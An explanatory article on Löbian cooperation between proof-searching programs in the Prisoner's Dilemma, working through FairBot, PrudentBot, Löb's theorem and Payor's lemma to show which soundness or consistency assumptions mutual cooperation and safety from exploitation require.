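# Does Löbian program cooperation depend on soundness and consistency assumptions?

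## What is Löbian cooperation, and what does the objection say?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Löbian cooperation is a way for two computer programs to cooperate in this game. Each program reads the other's source code before choosing, and cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate too. Löbian cooperation is named after the logician Martin Löb, whose theorem, published in 1955, explains why two such programs need not deadlock.

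Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the game these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the opponent does, switching from C to D raises a player's payoff by 1 and reduces the opponent's by 2. Both players therefore have a reason to defect, but if both do, they get 1 each instead of the 2 they would get by both cooperating. In a single round, with no reputation at stake and no chance to retaliate, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

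If the players are instead programs that receive each other's source code as input, a program can base its move on what the opponent's code does, so a player who submits a program that always defects may do worse as a result. Several authors, including J. V. Howard, R. Preston McAfee and Moshe Tennenholtz, arrived at the same simple program, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. Two copies of CliqueBot get 2 each. If a player replaces one copy with any other program, the remaining copy defects and that player gets at most 1.

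CliqueBot achieves cooperation, but only between exact copies of itself. Critch points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect against it, and that a version in C++ and a version in Python would defect against each other. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of approved partners, but then the programmer has done all the reasoning, and CliqueBot would still defect against a harmless program that isn't on the list. Simulating the opponent fails if both programs do it, because each runs the other, which runs the first, and neither finishes.

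FairBot, the agent that Barasz and colleagues put in CliqueBot's place, looks at what the opponent does and ignores how its code happens to read:

```
FairBot(X):                      # X is the opponent's source code
    if T proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Here "X(FairBot) = C" means that X cooperates when it reads FairBot's code, and T is the theory in which FairBot looks for proofs. FairBot has to refer to its own code, which it can do because standard techniques let a program contain a description of itself. If FairBot finds no proof that X cooperates, it defects (D).

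### Theories, proof searches and the box

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further sentences. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover zero, successor, addition, multiplication and induction over the natural numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the condition that matters for FairBot, which is that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A proof is then a finite text that a program can check line by line. To search for a proof of a sentence A, the program checks all finite texts, shortest first, until it finds a valid proof that ends in A. Arithmetic can also express statements about programs, because one can number the programs and write "program p, on input q, outputs C" as a claim about numbers.

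A search without a limit never reports failure. Taken literally, a FairBot with no proof to find would run forever and never reach its "else" line. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by treating their agents as arithmetical formulas: FairBot cooperates if a proof exists and defects if none exists, and running time does not come into it. (Critch's version, FairBot_k, stops after proofs of length k.)

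We can number proofs as we number programs, so "A has a proof in T" becomes the claim that some number codes a proof of A in T. Logicians write the arithmetical sentence for this claim as □A. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes □A from "T proves A", which is a mathematician's statement about T from outside. □A is a sentence in T's own language and can appear as a line inside a proof in T. In this notation, FairBot's code can be written as one equivalence: FairBot(X) = C if and only if □(X(FairBot) = C). T can prove this equivalence because it only restates the program.

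If T proves A, then T also proves □A, the sentence expressing that a proof of A exists, because checking a proof takes finitely many steps and T can reproduce the check. The converse is not guaranteed, since T might prove □A even though A has no proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: A has no proof, ¬A has a proof, and T proves ¬□A. A failed search for a proof of A establishes only the first.

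### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem concerns sentences of the form □A → A: if A has a proof, then A holds. For any theory T that includes PA,

> if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

Löb's theorem is surprising at first because it seems that anyone who relies on T should accept □A → A, so one would expect T to prove it for every A, even a false one. For example, if PA has no proof of 2 + 2 = 5, then the conditional "if 2 + 2 = 5 has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 5" is true simply because its first half is false. Yet PA cannot prove that conditional unless it also proves 2 + 2 = 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that although everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers, PA proves the formal version of this fact, □A → A, only in the trivial case where it already proves A.

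The same example yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA refutes 2 + 2 = 5, so within PA the conditional is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 5 has no proof", which is one way to express PA's consistency, written Con(PA). If PA proved Con(PA), then by Löb's theorem it would prove 2 + 2 = 5 and be inconsistent. The same argument shows that no consistent T that includes PA can prove Con(T).

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked what follows if a sentence is equivalent to its own provability. Löb's theorem answers that such a sentence is provable, even though it looks as if it could be either true or false. A FairBot facing its own copy produces a sentence of this kind, because it cooperates exactly when there is a proof that it cooperates. The two copies therefore cooperate, a result that Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev and derive from Löb's theorem. Most people expect them to defect, because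 each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch reports having seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists face the question without hints, and all of them, including Critch, got it wrong at first. Löb's theorem can also lead to defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies the mirror-image program, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects, and two copies of that program defect.

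### Consistency, soundness and the gap between them

How far we can trust a proof depends on the theory it comes from. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if every arithmetical sentence it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true.

Σ1-soundness lies between soundness and consistency. A Σ1 sentence says that there is a number with some property that a program can check for any given number. "This search succeeds" and "this program halts" are examples, and so is □A. A theory is Σ1-sound if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true, so if it proves that a search succeeds, the search does succeed. Every sound theory is Σ1-sound and every Σ1-sound theory is consistent, but neither converse holds. For example, a Σ1-sound theory can still prove false sentences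 of a more complicated form.

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence. Suppose T proves both A and ¬A, and let B be any sentence. A implies "A or B", and ¬A rules out A, so B follows. T therefore proves both "the opponent cooperates" and "the opponent defects" for every opponent.

A theory can be consistent without being sound. The standard example is PA+¬Con(PA), which adds to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is this theory. If adding ¬Con(PA) to PA led to a contradiction, PA would prove Con(PA), and by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent PA could do that. But if PA is consistent, the added axiom is false, so the theory is unsound. It proves that some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1, although no number does. For each particular number, it also proves, correctly, that the number codes no such proof. These theorems don't contradict each other, because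 refuting the existence claim would take a single proof covering all numbers at once, and the theory has none.

The false axiom is a Σ1 sentence, so PA+¬Con(PA) is not even Σ1-sound. Suppose a program searches for a PA-proof of 0 = 1 and halts if it finds one. PA+¬Con(PA) proves that this program halts, but in fact it runs forever.

### The objection

The literature on FairBot openly relies on soundness. Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, and they say FairBot has this property "presuming that Peano Arithmetic is sound". Twelve years later, Duclaux and colleagues, whose results come with computer-checked proofs, still assume throughout that the programs' proof system is sound. In an appendix, they derive this assumption from outside the system, using the facts that the natural numbers satisfy the axioms and that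 whatever a theory proves holds wherever its axioms hold. Their proof that such agents are unexploitable rests on that step. Levine assumes only that what Peano Arithmetic proves about the outputs of the programs in question is true. This is also a condition on the theory, and FairBot's code doesn't check it.

It is hard to see how FairBot could check that T is sound. If T is consistent and includes PA, it does not prove Con(T), and soundness is stronger than consistency. Adding axioms does not solve the problem. The theory PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom Con(PA), proves that PA is consistent but not that PA+1 is, and the same happens at every further step. Commenters on *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, a set of lecture notes on the logic used at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered letting the agent assume that its own current system is consistent.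 This would make the system inconsistent, because it would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem no consistent theory that includes PA does so.

At its strongest, the objection is that Löbian cooperation works only for idealised reasoners that prove only true statements, and that nobody can build a guarantee of this into the reasoner itself. If a designer adds one false axiom, the agent has the same program but a worse theory. If that theory is still consistent, no contradiction will ever reveal the mistake, as PA+¬Con(PA) shows. If it is inconsistent, the agent can prove anything about any agent.

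The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gödel's second theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself. The theorem leaves room for a conclusive argument for the theory's consistency by other means, and such arguments exist for many theories. The objection therefore supports the claim that the guarantees depend on a fact about T that T cannot prove, but not the claim that PA is suspect.

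But "the guarantees" covers two claims. The first is that a FairBot and its copy end up at (C, C), and the second is that a FairBot is never exploited, meaning it never gets the payoff of 0 by cooperating with an opponent that defects. Barasz and colleagues presume soundness for the second claim, and it is not obvious that the first needs the same presumption, or any. If T is unsound, or even inconsistent, do two FairBots still cooperate, and is a FairBot still safe from exploitation?

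## Do two FairBots need a sound or consistent theory in order to cooperate?

Two FairBots cooperate even if the theory in which they search for proofs is unsound or inconsistent. The proof that they cooperate is short enough to check line by line for hidden assumptions about the theory.

### The proof for two agents

Barasz and colleagues first apply Löb's theorem to a FairBot facing its own copy. They then give a longer proof for two separately written programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂, which does not use the fact that the two act alike. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁", and write ∧ for "and". The paper uses PA, but T can be any theory that includes PA:

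1. T proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. T proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. T proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. T proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. T proves A ∧ B.

Line 1 restates the code. FairBot₂ cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot₁ cooperates with it (□A → B), and likewise for FairBot₁ (□B → A). Line 2 combines the two conditionals. Line 3 holds because one more step turns a proof of "A and B" into a proof of A, and likewise of B. Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, and line 5 follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

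According to line 4, if A ∧ B has a proof, then A ∧ B is true. T proves this from the programs' code, because both programs look for a proof of A ∧ B and cooperate when they find one. The proof doesn't need to assume that T is sound, which would mean that every sentence T proves is true. Line 4 covers only A ∧ B, so it holds even if T proves falsehoods about other matters.

The box in line 1 puzzled a reader of LessWrong, the online forum where Barasz and colleagues announced their paper. For a FairBot facing its copy, the paper says that "by inspection of FairBot" PA proves □F → F, where F is the sentence "FairBot cooperates with its copy". The reader objected that FairBot is coded to cooperate if F is a theorem, so the left side should be F without a box. Another commenter replied that "F is a theorem of PA" and "F has a proof in PA" mean the same thing, which is what □F expresses. Without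 the box, the line would read F → F, which holds for any sentence, regardless of FairBot's code. The box refers to the proof of F that FairBot searches for, while "PA proves" means that we can prove the whole implication in PA by examining FairBot's code.

### What Löb's theorem uses

Line 5 depends on Löb's theorem, so any assumption hidden in that theorem would carry over to the FairBots. Barasz and colleagues state it for any formal system that includes PA, with no condition that the system be consistent. Its proof relies on three rules for □, in which X and Y can be any sentences:

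- Necessitation: if T proves X, then T proves □X.
- Distribution: T proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
- Internal necessitation: T proves □X → □□X.

The proof also needs a self-referential sentence. Suppose T proves □P → P. The techniques that let a program contain a description of itself also yield a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. If P says that the agents cooperate, then L amounts to what *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* puts as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate". *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) gives a compact proof from these ingredients. With every step on its own line, it runs:

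| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | L is equivalent to □L → P |
| 2 | □L → □(□L → P) | necessitation and distribution, from 1 |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □P) | distribution, from 2 |
| 4 | □L → □P | internal necessitation supplies □□L |
| 5 | □L → P | the assumption □P → P |
| 6 | L | L is equivalent to line 5 |
| 7 | □L | necessitation, from 6 |
| 8 | P | from 5 and 7 |

The three rules concern only which proofs exist. None of them requires T to prove only truths or to be free of contradictions. Necessitation holds because T can check proofs, and internal necessitation holds because that argument can be carried out in T. Distribution holds because a proof of X → Y and a proof of X can be combined into a proof of Y with one more step.

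This all still holds if a designer adds a false axiom to PA. Every proof in PA remains a proof in the larger theory, and a program can still check proofs mechanically. The three rules therefore hold for every theory that includes PA and whose axioms a program can recognise. Even an inconsistent theory qualifies, because it proves every sentence, including those that the rules require.

### From a proof to an action

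Line 5 establishes that a proof of B exists in T, so FairBot₁'s search finds that proof or a shorter proof of B, and its code then returns C. FairBot₂ finds a proof of A in the same way and also returns C. B is therefore true because FairBot₂'s search succeeded. The proof of B in T would not be enough by itself to make B true, since T may be unsound. Neither the programs nor the person predicting their actions has to trust T.

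In their machine-checked work, Duclaux and colleagues also assume soundness to rule out exploitation and to show that some searches fail, as when their version of FairBot looks for a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Their proof that this FairBot cooperates with its copy, which concerns searches of limited length, does not assume soundness. It uses a version of Löb's theorem to show that each copy's search succeeds, and the action then follows from the code.

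A parallel argument that the two FairBots defect would need T to prove its own consistency, which the argument for cooperation does not require. Barasz and colleagues remark that mutual defection seems just as coherent philosophically, but that FairBot's "positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry, since it cooperates on finding a proof and defects on finding none. A proof of defection would need its own version of line 4, namely that if "both defect" has a proof, then both defect. But FairBot₁ defects only if B has no proof, and a proof that B is false rules out a proof of B only if T is consistent. If T is consistent, it cannot prove that it is, so it cannot prove this step.

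### Theories that contradict each other

The two FairBots can cooperate even if their theories contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1, which adds the axiom Con(PA) to PA, and one that searches in PA+¬Con(PA).

To see why, let FairBot₁ use PA+1 and FairBot₂ use PA+¬Con(PA). Write □₁ and □₂ for provability in these theories, and let □ now mean provability in PA. PA proves □₁B → A and □₂A → B from the programs' code. PA also proves that every PA-proof is a proof in each of the larger theories, so it proves □B → □₁B and □A → □₂A. PA therefore proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), as before. Löb's theorem for PA then gives a PA-proof of A ∧ B, and both programs' searches succeed because they cover PA-proofs.

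In general, Barasz and colleagues require a theory S for which Löb's theorem holds and whose theorems are all theorems of each agent's own theory. S must also be able to prove that each agent's theory includes all of S's theorems. In the example, S is PA, and the proof uses neither of the two conflicting axioms.

This particular pair would cooperate even without Löb's theorem. PA+¬Con(PA) proves that PA is inconsistent, and hence that PA+1 is inconsistent too and proves everything, including B. It therefore proves that FairBot₁ will find a proof of B and cooperate. This is a bad argument for a true conclusion, but FairBot₂ cooperates whether it finds this proof or the Löbian one first. Against other opponents, a bad argument can lead to a false conclusion, which makes FairBot₂ exploitable. The argument from the common core is more general because it works whatever axioms the two theories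 add to PA.

PrudentBot is less tolerant of differences between theories than FairBot. Besides a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, PrudentBot requires a proof, in a stronger theory, that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. In the discussion of the announcement of Barasz and colleagues' paper, one co-author explained that two PrudentBots cooperate only if the stronger theory of each proves the consistency of the theory in which the other looks for cooperation. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 does not cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because PA+1 does not prove its own consistency. The co-author prefers a design that looks for cooperation in PA but tests the opponent against DefectBot in PA+N for some large N, which lets it cooperate with more programs.

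Consistency matters to PrudentBot because proving that a proof-searching opponent defects requires proving that the opponent's search fails. But even PrudentBot only needs its stronger theory to prove the consistency statement. PrudentBot's search can succeed whether or not that statement is true.

### Cooperation with an inconsistent theory

If T is inconsistent, two FairBots cooperate for a much simpler reason. Since T proves every sentence, each FairBot finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. T also proves that the opponent defects, but FairBot never looks for that proof.

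A FairBot with an inconsistent theory cooperates with every opponent, including DefectBot, so, as a LessWrong commenter observed, it is just CooperateBot. Its cooperation is therefore no evidence of fairness and gives us no information about the opponent. By contrast, when two FairBots with a consistent theory cooperate, each has a proof about the other that it might not have about a different opponent. The theorem that two FairBots cooperate holds even if their theory is inconsistent, but only because it doesn't cover how FairBot treats other opponents.

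### Payor's lemma

A result by James Payor shortens the list of premises further. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch presents it as a replacement for Löb's theorem in proofs that a group cooperates. Payor's lemma originally said that if T proves x ↔ □(□x → x), then T proves x. Critch noticed that the proof uses only one direction, so it is enough for T to prove □(□x → x) → x. The proof takes six lines:

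1. T proves x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. T proves □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. T proves □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. T proves □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. T proves □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. T proves x, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x → x as saying that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it will. Critch points out that this is not trivial, because a formal verifier can have bugs. The assumption in line 3 is that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy in this sense. Trustworthiness then follows in line 4, so nobody has to assume it. As in the proof for two FairBots, it concerns a single sentence and follows from how the agents act.

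Critch's theorem applies the lemma to three agents, each with its own proof system that extends PA. Let E be the sentence "all three cooperate", and let ■X mean that X has a proof in all three systems. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves ■E → E. If all three systems prove ■E → E, then all three agents cooperate, which gives ■(■E → E) → E. This is the lemma's assumption, with E for x and ■ for □, so E has a proof and everyone cooperates. A commenter noted that the lemma requires only necessitation and distribution, which ■ satisfies, so ■ doesn't have to describe a proof system of its own. Critch counts about 6 lines for the proof of cooperation, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

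The proof of Payor's lemma uses neither internal necessitation nor the extra sentence L. The agents' code still refers to the agents themselves and to each other, but the proof adds no further self-reference. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, meaning every logic of □ with the rules of necessitation and distribution.

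If the agents use a consistent theory that includes PA, they can't cooperate for the perverse reason that worried some readers of Critch's post. These readers worried that an agent might prove that E has no proof, in which case ■E → E would hold trivially and the agent would cooperate anyway. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so a theory that proves some sentence has no proof in it also proves its own consistency, which a consistent theory that includes PA can't do.

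Payor's lemma changes the proof more than it changes the agents. For two players, Payor's condition is that A holds exactly when □(□A → B) does, and *Is there only one FairBot?* observes that this is equivalent to FairBot's condition, A ↔ □B. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) offers five ways to avoid Löb's theorem, but Payor later added a note expressing a similar doubt, that they may be closer to the theorem than they first seemed.

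In the discussion under Critch's post, Payor makes a different complaint, that Löbian proofs are a bad model of agents who reason correctly about how their own choice affects the opponent, see that mutual cooperation is possible, and then choose it. FairBot never compares what would happen if it cooperated with what would happen if it defected. The arrow in these formulas also doesn't capture "would", since "if Alice cooperates, Bob cooperates" is true whenever Alice defects. This is a fair criticism of Löbian cooperation as a model of rational choice, but it doesn't change the result, because the programs cooperate whether or not their reasons are good.

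### What can break cooperation

Cooperation can fail when T is too weak to prove what the opponent's code does, which line 1 of the two-agent proof requires. PA can prove this for FairBot, and so can any theory that adds axioms to PA. But if an agent has an outdated copy of its opponent's code, or a wrong description of the programming language, its proofs are about a different program.

Two FairBots can also fail to cooperate if their theories lack a common core. Suppose one searches for proofs in PA and the other in a theory of addition without multiplication. The weaker theory cannot express general claims about what programs do, so the second FairBot finds no proof that its opponent cooperates, and it defects.

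A reasoner may also lack the rules for □. According to *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Löb's theorem fails in reflective theories of logical uncertainty, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about those probabilities. The proof for two FairBots does not apply to agents that reason this way.

FairBots with a sound prover can also fail to cooperate. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* proposes a tournament in which an agent's theorem prover can be any function that always halts and never accepts a false statement. A prover that rejects every statement meets both conditions, but two FairBots that rely on it defect against each other.

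## What must be true of the theory for the agent to be safe from exploitation?

FairBot's cooperation with its copy needs neither soundness nor consistency, but its safety depends on whether T proves false sentences about what its opponent does. FairBot cooperates with an opponent X only if T proves the sentence "X(FairBot) = C". If that sentence is true, X cooperates and both get 2. FairBot gets 0 only when T proves the sentence and it is false. Other false theorems do no harm unless they help T prove that X cooperates.

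The proof must also be about the match being played. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, a separate program that contains a copy of FairBot's code and cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Suppose an opponent cooperates with FairBot's exact code and defects against everything else. JustBot cooperates with this opponent, which defects, so the opponent gets 3 and JustBot gets 0. JustBot is exploited even though PA has proved nothing false, because the proof is about the opponent's match with FairBot.

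### How much soundness each kind of opponent requires

If the opponent X halts when it reads FairBot's code, the consistency of T is enough to keep FairBot safe. X's run is then a finite series of steps, so any T that includes PA can prove what X outputs. If the output is D, T proves that X does not cooperate, so a consistent T cannot also prove that X cooperates. Consistency is also necessary, because a FairBot with an inconsistent theory cooperates even with DefectBot, which halts at once.

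Some opponents never halt, such as a program that searches for a proof that does not exist. They never cooperate, so they count as defectors. For these opponents, "X(FairBot) = C" means that a computation eventually outputs C, which is a Σ1 sentence. If X runs forever, there is no complete run from which T could refute this sentence, so T can be consistent and still prove that X cooperates. Σ1-soundness rules this out because a Σ1-sound theory proves that a computation outputs C only if it does.

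Consistency is not enough to protect FairBot from exploitation. Suppose T is consistent but proves that some number has a property P, which a program can check, when in fact no number has it. An opponent can test 0, 1, 2 and so on, and cooperate if it finds a number with property P. T proves that this opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates, but the opponent searches forever and never does.

### An opponent that searches for a contradiction

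The theory PA+¬Con(PA), which is consistent if PA is, gives a concrete case. Let FairBot search for proofs in this theory, T, and let its opponent be the following program, which cooperates if and only if T is inconsistent:

```
ContradictionBot(Y):             # Y is the opponent's code, which it ignores
    for each finite text t, shortest first:
        if t is a proof of 0 = 1 in T:
            return C
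```

FairBot loses to it in four steps:

1. By its added axiom, T proves that PA contains a proof of 0 = 1.
2. T also proves that every PA-proof is a T-proof, so it proves that ContradictionBot will find a proof of 0 = 1 and cooperate.
3. FairBot finds this proof about ContradictionBot and cooperates.
4. T is in fact consistent, so ContradictionBot searches forever and never cooperates. FairBot gets 0.

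Suppose instead that ContradictionBot checks only texts of up to N symbols and defects if none of them is a proof of 0 = 1. This version halts and defects. T can prove, by checking the same finite list, that none of the texts is such a proof. This does not contradict T's false axiom, which is only that a proof of some length exists. T then proves that the opponent defects and, because T is consistent, does not prove that it cooperates. FairBot therefore defects, and both get 1. Even with this false axiom, FairBot is safe from every opponent that halts.

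### Opponents that act on failed searches

A modal agent's action depends on what is provable about its opponent, and it may cooperate because a proof does not exist. An ordinary program can't confirm this by unlimited search, because the search would never end. *Modal combat*, an article on the mathematics website Arbital, therefore gives the agents a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a given program halts. The sentence "X cooperates" can then combine claims that proofs exist with claims that they don't, so it need not be Σ1.

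In a forum discussion of one such agent, a commenter suggested that Δ2-soundness would be enough. A theory is Δ2-sound if every Δ2 sentence it proves is true. A sentence is Δ2 if PA proves it equivalent both to a sentence of the form "there is an x such that for every y, R(x, y)" and to one of the form "for every x there is a y such that S(x, y)", where a program can check R and S for any given pair of numbers.

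Δ2-soundness is equivalent to Σ1-soundness. Every Σ1 sentence is Δ2, so Δ2-soundness implies Σ1-soundness. For the converse, suppose that a Σ1-sound T proves a Δ2 sentence, written as "for every x there is a y such that S(x, y)". Then for each number n, T proves "there is a y such that S(n, y)", which is a Σ1 sentence and therefore true. Since this holds for every n, the Δ2 sentence is true. A theory that keeps FairBot safe from programs that may not halt therefore also keeps it safe from modal agents.

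Full soundness is necessary only if opponents are defined still more broadly. Barasz and colleagues count any arithmetical formula with one free variable as an agent, even if no program could compute its action. If T proves any false sentence S, then the formula "cooperate if and only if S" defects, while T proves that it cooperates. Their presumption that PA is sound fits this definition, but it is stronger than safety requires when opponents are programs.

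A consistent T can't prove that it meets any of these conditions, but FairBot's code doesn't require such a proof. FairBot's safety depends on whether T is in fact sound enough. Barasz and colleagues base their claim that FairBot is safe on our own trust in its theory. James Payor makes a similar point in a forum comment, saying that we trust the theory's soundness from outside the theory.

### PrudentBot and its stronger theory

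FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the extra point:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test because it cooperates with DefectBot too. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent needs to consider how its opponent acts towards a third program. If an agent considers only how its opponent acts towards the agent itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because PA proves that FairBot cooperates with such an agent, and an agent that looks only at provability then can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

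The DefectBot test uses PA+1 because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA proves the false sentence that DefectBot cooperates. As Arbital notes, this condition reduces to □⊥, the statement that PA proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot exactly when PA is consistent, and PA+1 proves that PA is consistent but PA doesn't. If PrudentBot ran both tests in PA, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copy.

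PrudentBot's safety doesn't depend on whether PA+1 is sound. PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, so it is safe whenever that theorem is true. An error in PA+1 could make PrudentBot cooperate with CooperateBot and get 2 instead of 3, but it could not reduce the payoff to 0. Barasz and colleagues can therefore recommend a much stronger theory for the DefectBot test "without thereby sacrificing safety".

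### Reading the actions off a chain of worlds

We can compute how two modal agents act, whether the theory is sound or unsound, without writing out any proofs. The method comes from provability logic, the logic of □. Barasz and colleagues refer readers to George Boolos's textbook *The Logic of Provability* for this logic. The method uses a chain of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. □A holds at world n if A holds at every lower world, a rule given in Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*. "And", "or" and "not" work as usual within each world, and ⊥ holds at none of them.

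World 0 has no worlds below it, so □A holds there for every A, including ⊥. It represents an inconsistent theory, which proves everything. At world 1, □⊥ fails because ⊥ fails at world 0, but □□⊥ holds because □⊥ holds at world 0. World 1 therefore represents a consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency, such as PA+¬Con(PA). For a sound theory, □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on are all false. No single world makes them all false, but each is false from some world onwards, so we use the high worlds to determine how a sound theory behaves.

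These few sentences are enough to determine the outcome of any match between modal agents. The agents' formulas refer to each other in a circle. The fixed point theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin, replaces such a circle with an equivalent formula that doesn't refer to itself. For two modal agents, this formula is a combination of □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* explains why the agents' actions eventually stop changing as we go up the chain of worlds. Once A fails at some world, □A fails at every higher world, so each □-sentence changes from true to false at most once, and an agent's formula contains only finitely many of them.

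PA+1 needs one more rule. Its extra axiom, ¬□⊥, fails only at world 0, so "PA+1 proves A" holds at world n if A holds at every lower world except world 0. In the table below, T replaces PA, and T + Con(T) replaces PA+1. Both players use the same T.

| Player | Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | FairBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | PrudentBot | C | C | C |
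| FairBot | DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot | CooperateBot | C | C | D |
| PrudentBot with both tests in T | its own copy | C | D | D |
| FairBot | ContradictionBot | C | C | D |
| ContradictionBot | FairBot | C | D | D |

We fill in each row from left to right. FairBot cooperates at a world if its opponent cooperates at every lower world. At world 0 this holds automatically, so two FairBots both cooperate there. They therefore also cooperate at world 1, then world 2, and so on. DefectBot defects at world 0, so FairBot defects against it from world 1 onwards.

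PrudentBot always finds a proof that CooperateBot cooperates with it, so its action against CooperateBot depends only on the DefectBot test. This test checks every lower world except world 0. At worlds 0 and 1 there are no such worlds, so CooperateBot passes and PrudentBot cooperates. At world 2, the test checks world 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot fails and PrudentBot defects.

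PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, where every statement is provable, and defects against it from world 1 onwards. The DefectBot test skips world 0, so a copy of PrudentBot passes it at every world, and the two PrudentBots always cooperate, as two FairBots do. If PrudentBot ran this test in T, the test would include world 0, and the copy would fail it from world 1 onwards.

The last two rows repeat the counterexample, in which FairBot cooperates and ContradictionBot defects at world 1. FairBot still defects against DefectBot there, because a consistent theory is enough to protect it against an opponent that halts. PrudentBot's mistake at world 1 does less harm. A theory that proves its own inconsistency becomes inconsistent when we add Con(T), so every opponent passes the DefectBot test and PrudentBot acts like FairBot.

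LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that for any pair of the agents they define, some theory PA+n proves how the two act. Raising n means ignoring more of the lowest worlds in the chain. PA+2, for example, ignores worlds 0 and 1, so it proves that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

### Two disputes about consistency

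Agents that combine several theories need more care. In 2012 Patrick LaVictoire proposed an early version of FairBot that searched for proofs in PA, then PA+1, and so on up to PA+3, acting on what it found at each stage. His argument needed PA+3 to prove that this FairBot cooperates if PA+3 proves that the opponent M cooperates. A reader asked how PA+3 could rule out an earlier proof, in one of the weaker theories, that M defects. Together with a proof that M cooperates, such a proof would make PA+3 inconsistent, but PA+3 can't assume its own consistency.

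LaVictoire agreed that this was a real problem, and Benja Fallenstein offered a repair. Suppose, reasoning in PA+3, that PA+3 proves that M cooperates but FairBot defects. Then:

1. FairBot must have found a proof in a weaker theory that M defects, so PA+2 proves that M defects.
2. PA+3 accepts this conclusion of PA+2, so M defects.
3. By an earlier step in LaVictoire's argument, if PA+3 proves that FairBot cooperates, then M cooperates. Since M defects, PA+3 does not prove that FairBot cooperates.
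4. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA+3 must be consistent.
5. But PA+3 proves that M cooperates and, because it includes PA+2, also that M defects. This is a contradiction.

Fallenstein's argument derives the consistency of PA+3 from the supposition that FairBot defects, rather than assuming it, and then refutes the supposition. LaVictoire accepted this repair. The second step needs the most care, because PA+3 adds only the axiom that PA+2 is consistent. This axiom is enough if PA+2 would prove M's cooperation whenever M cooperates, for the same reason that consistency is enough against opponents that halt. For other opponents, PA+3 must prove something stronger about PA+2.

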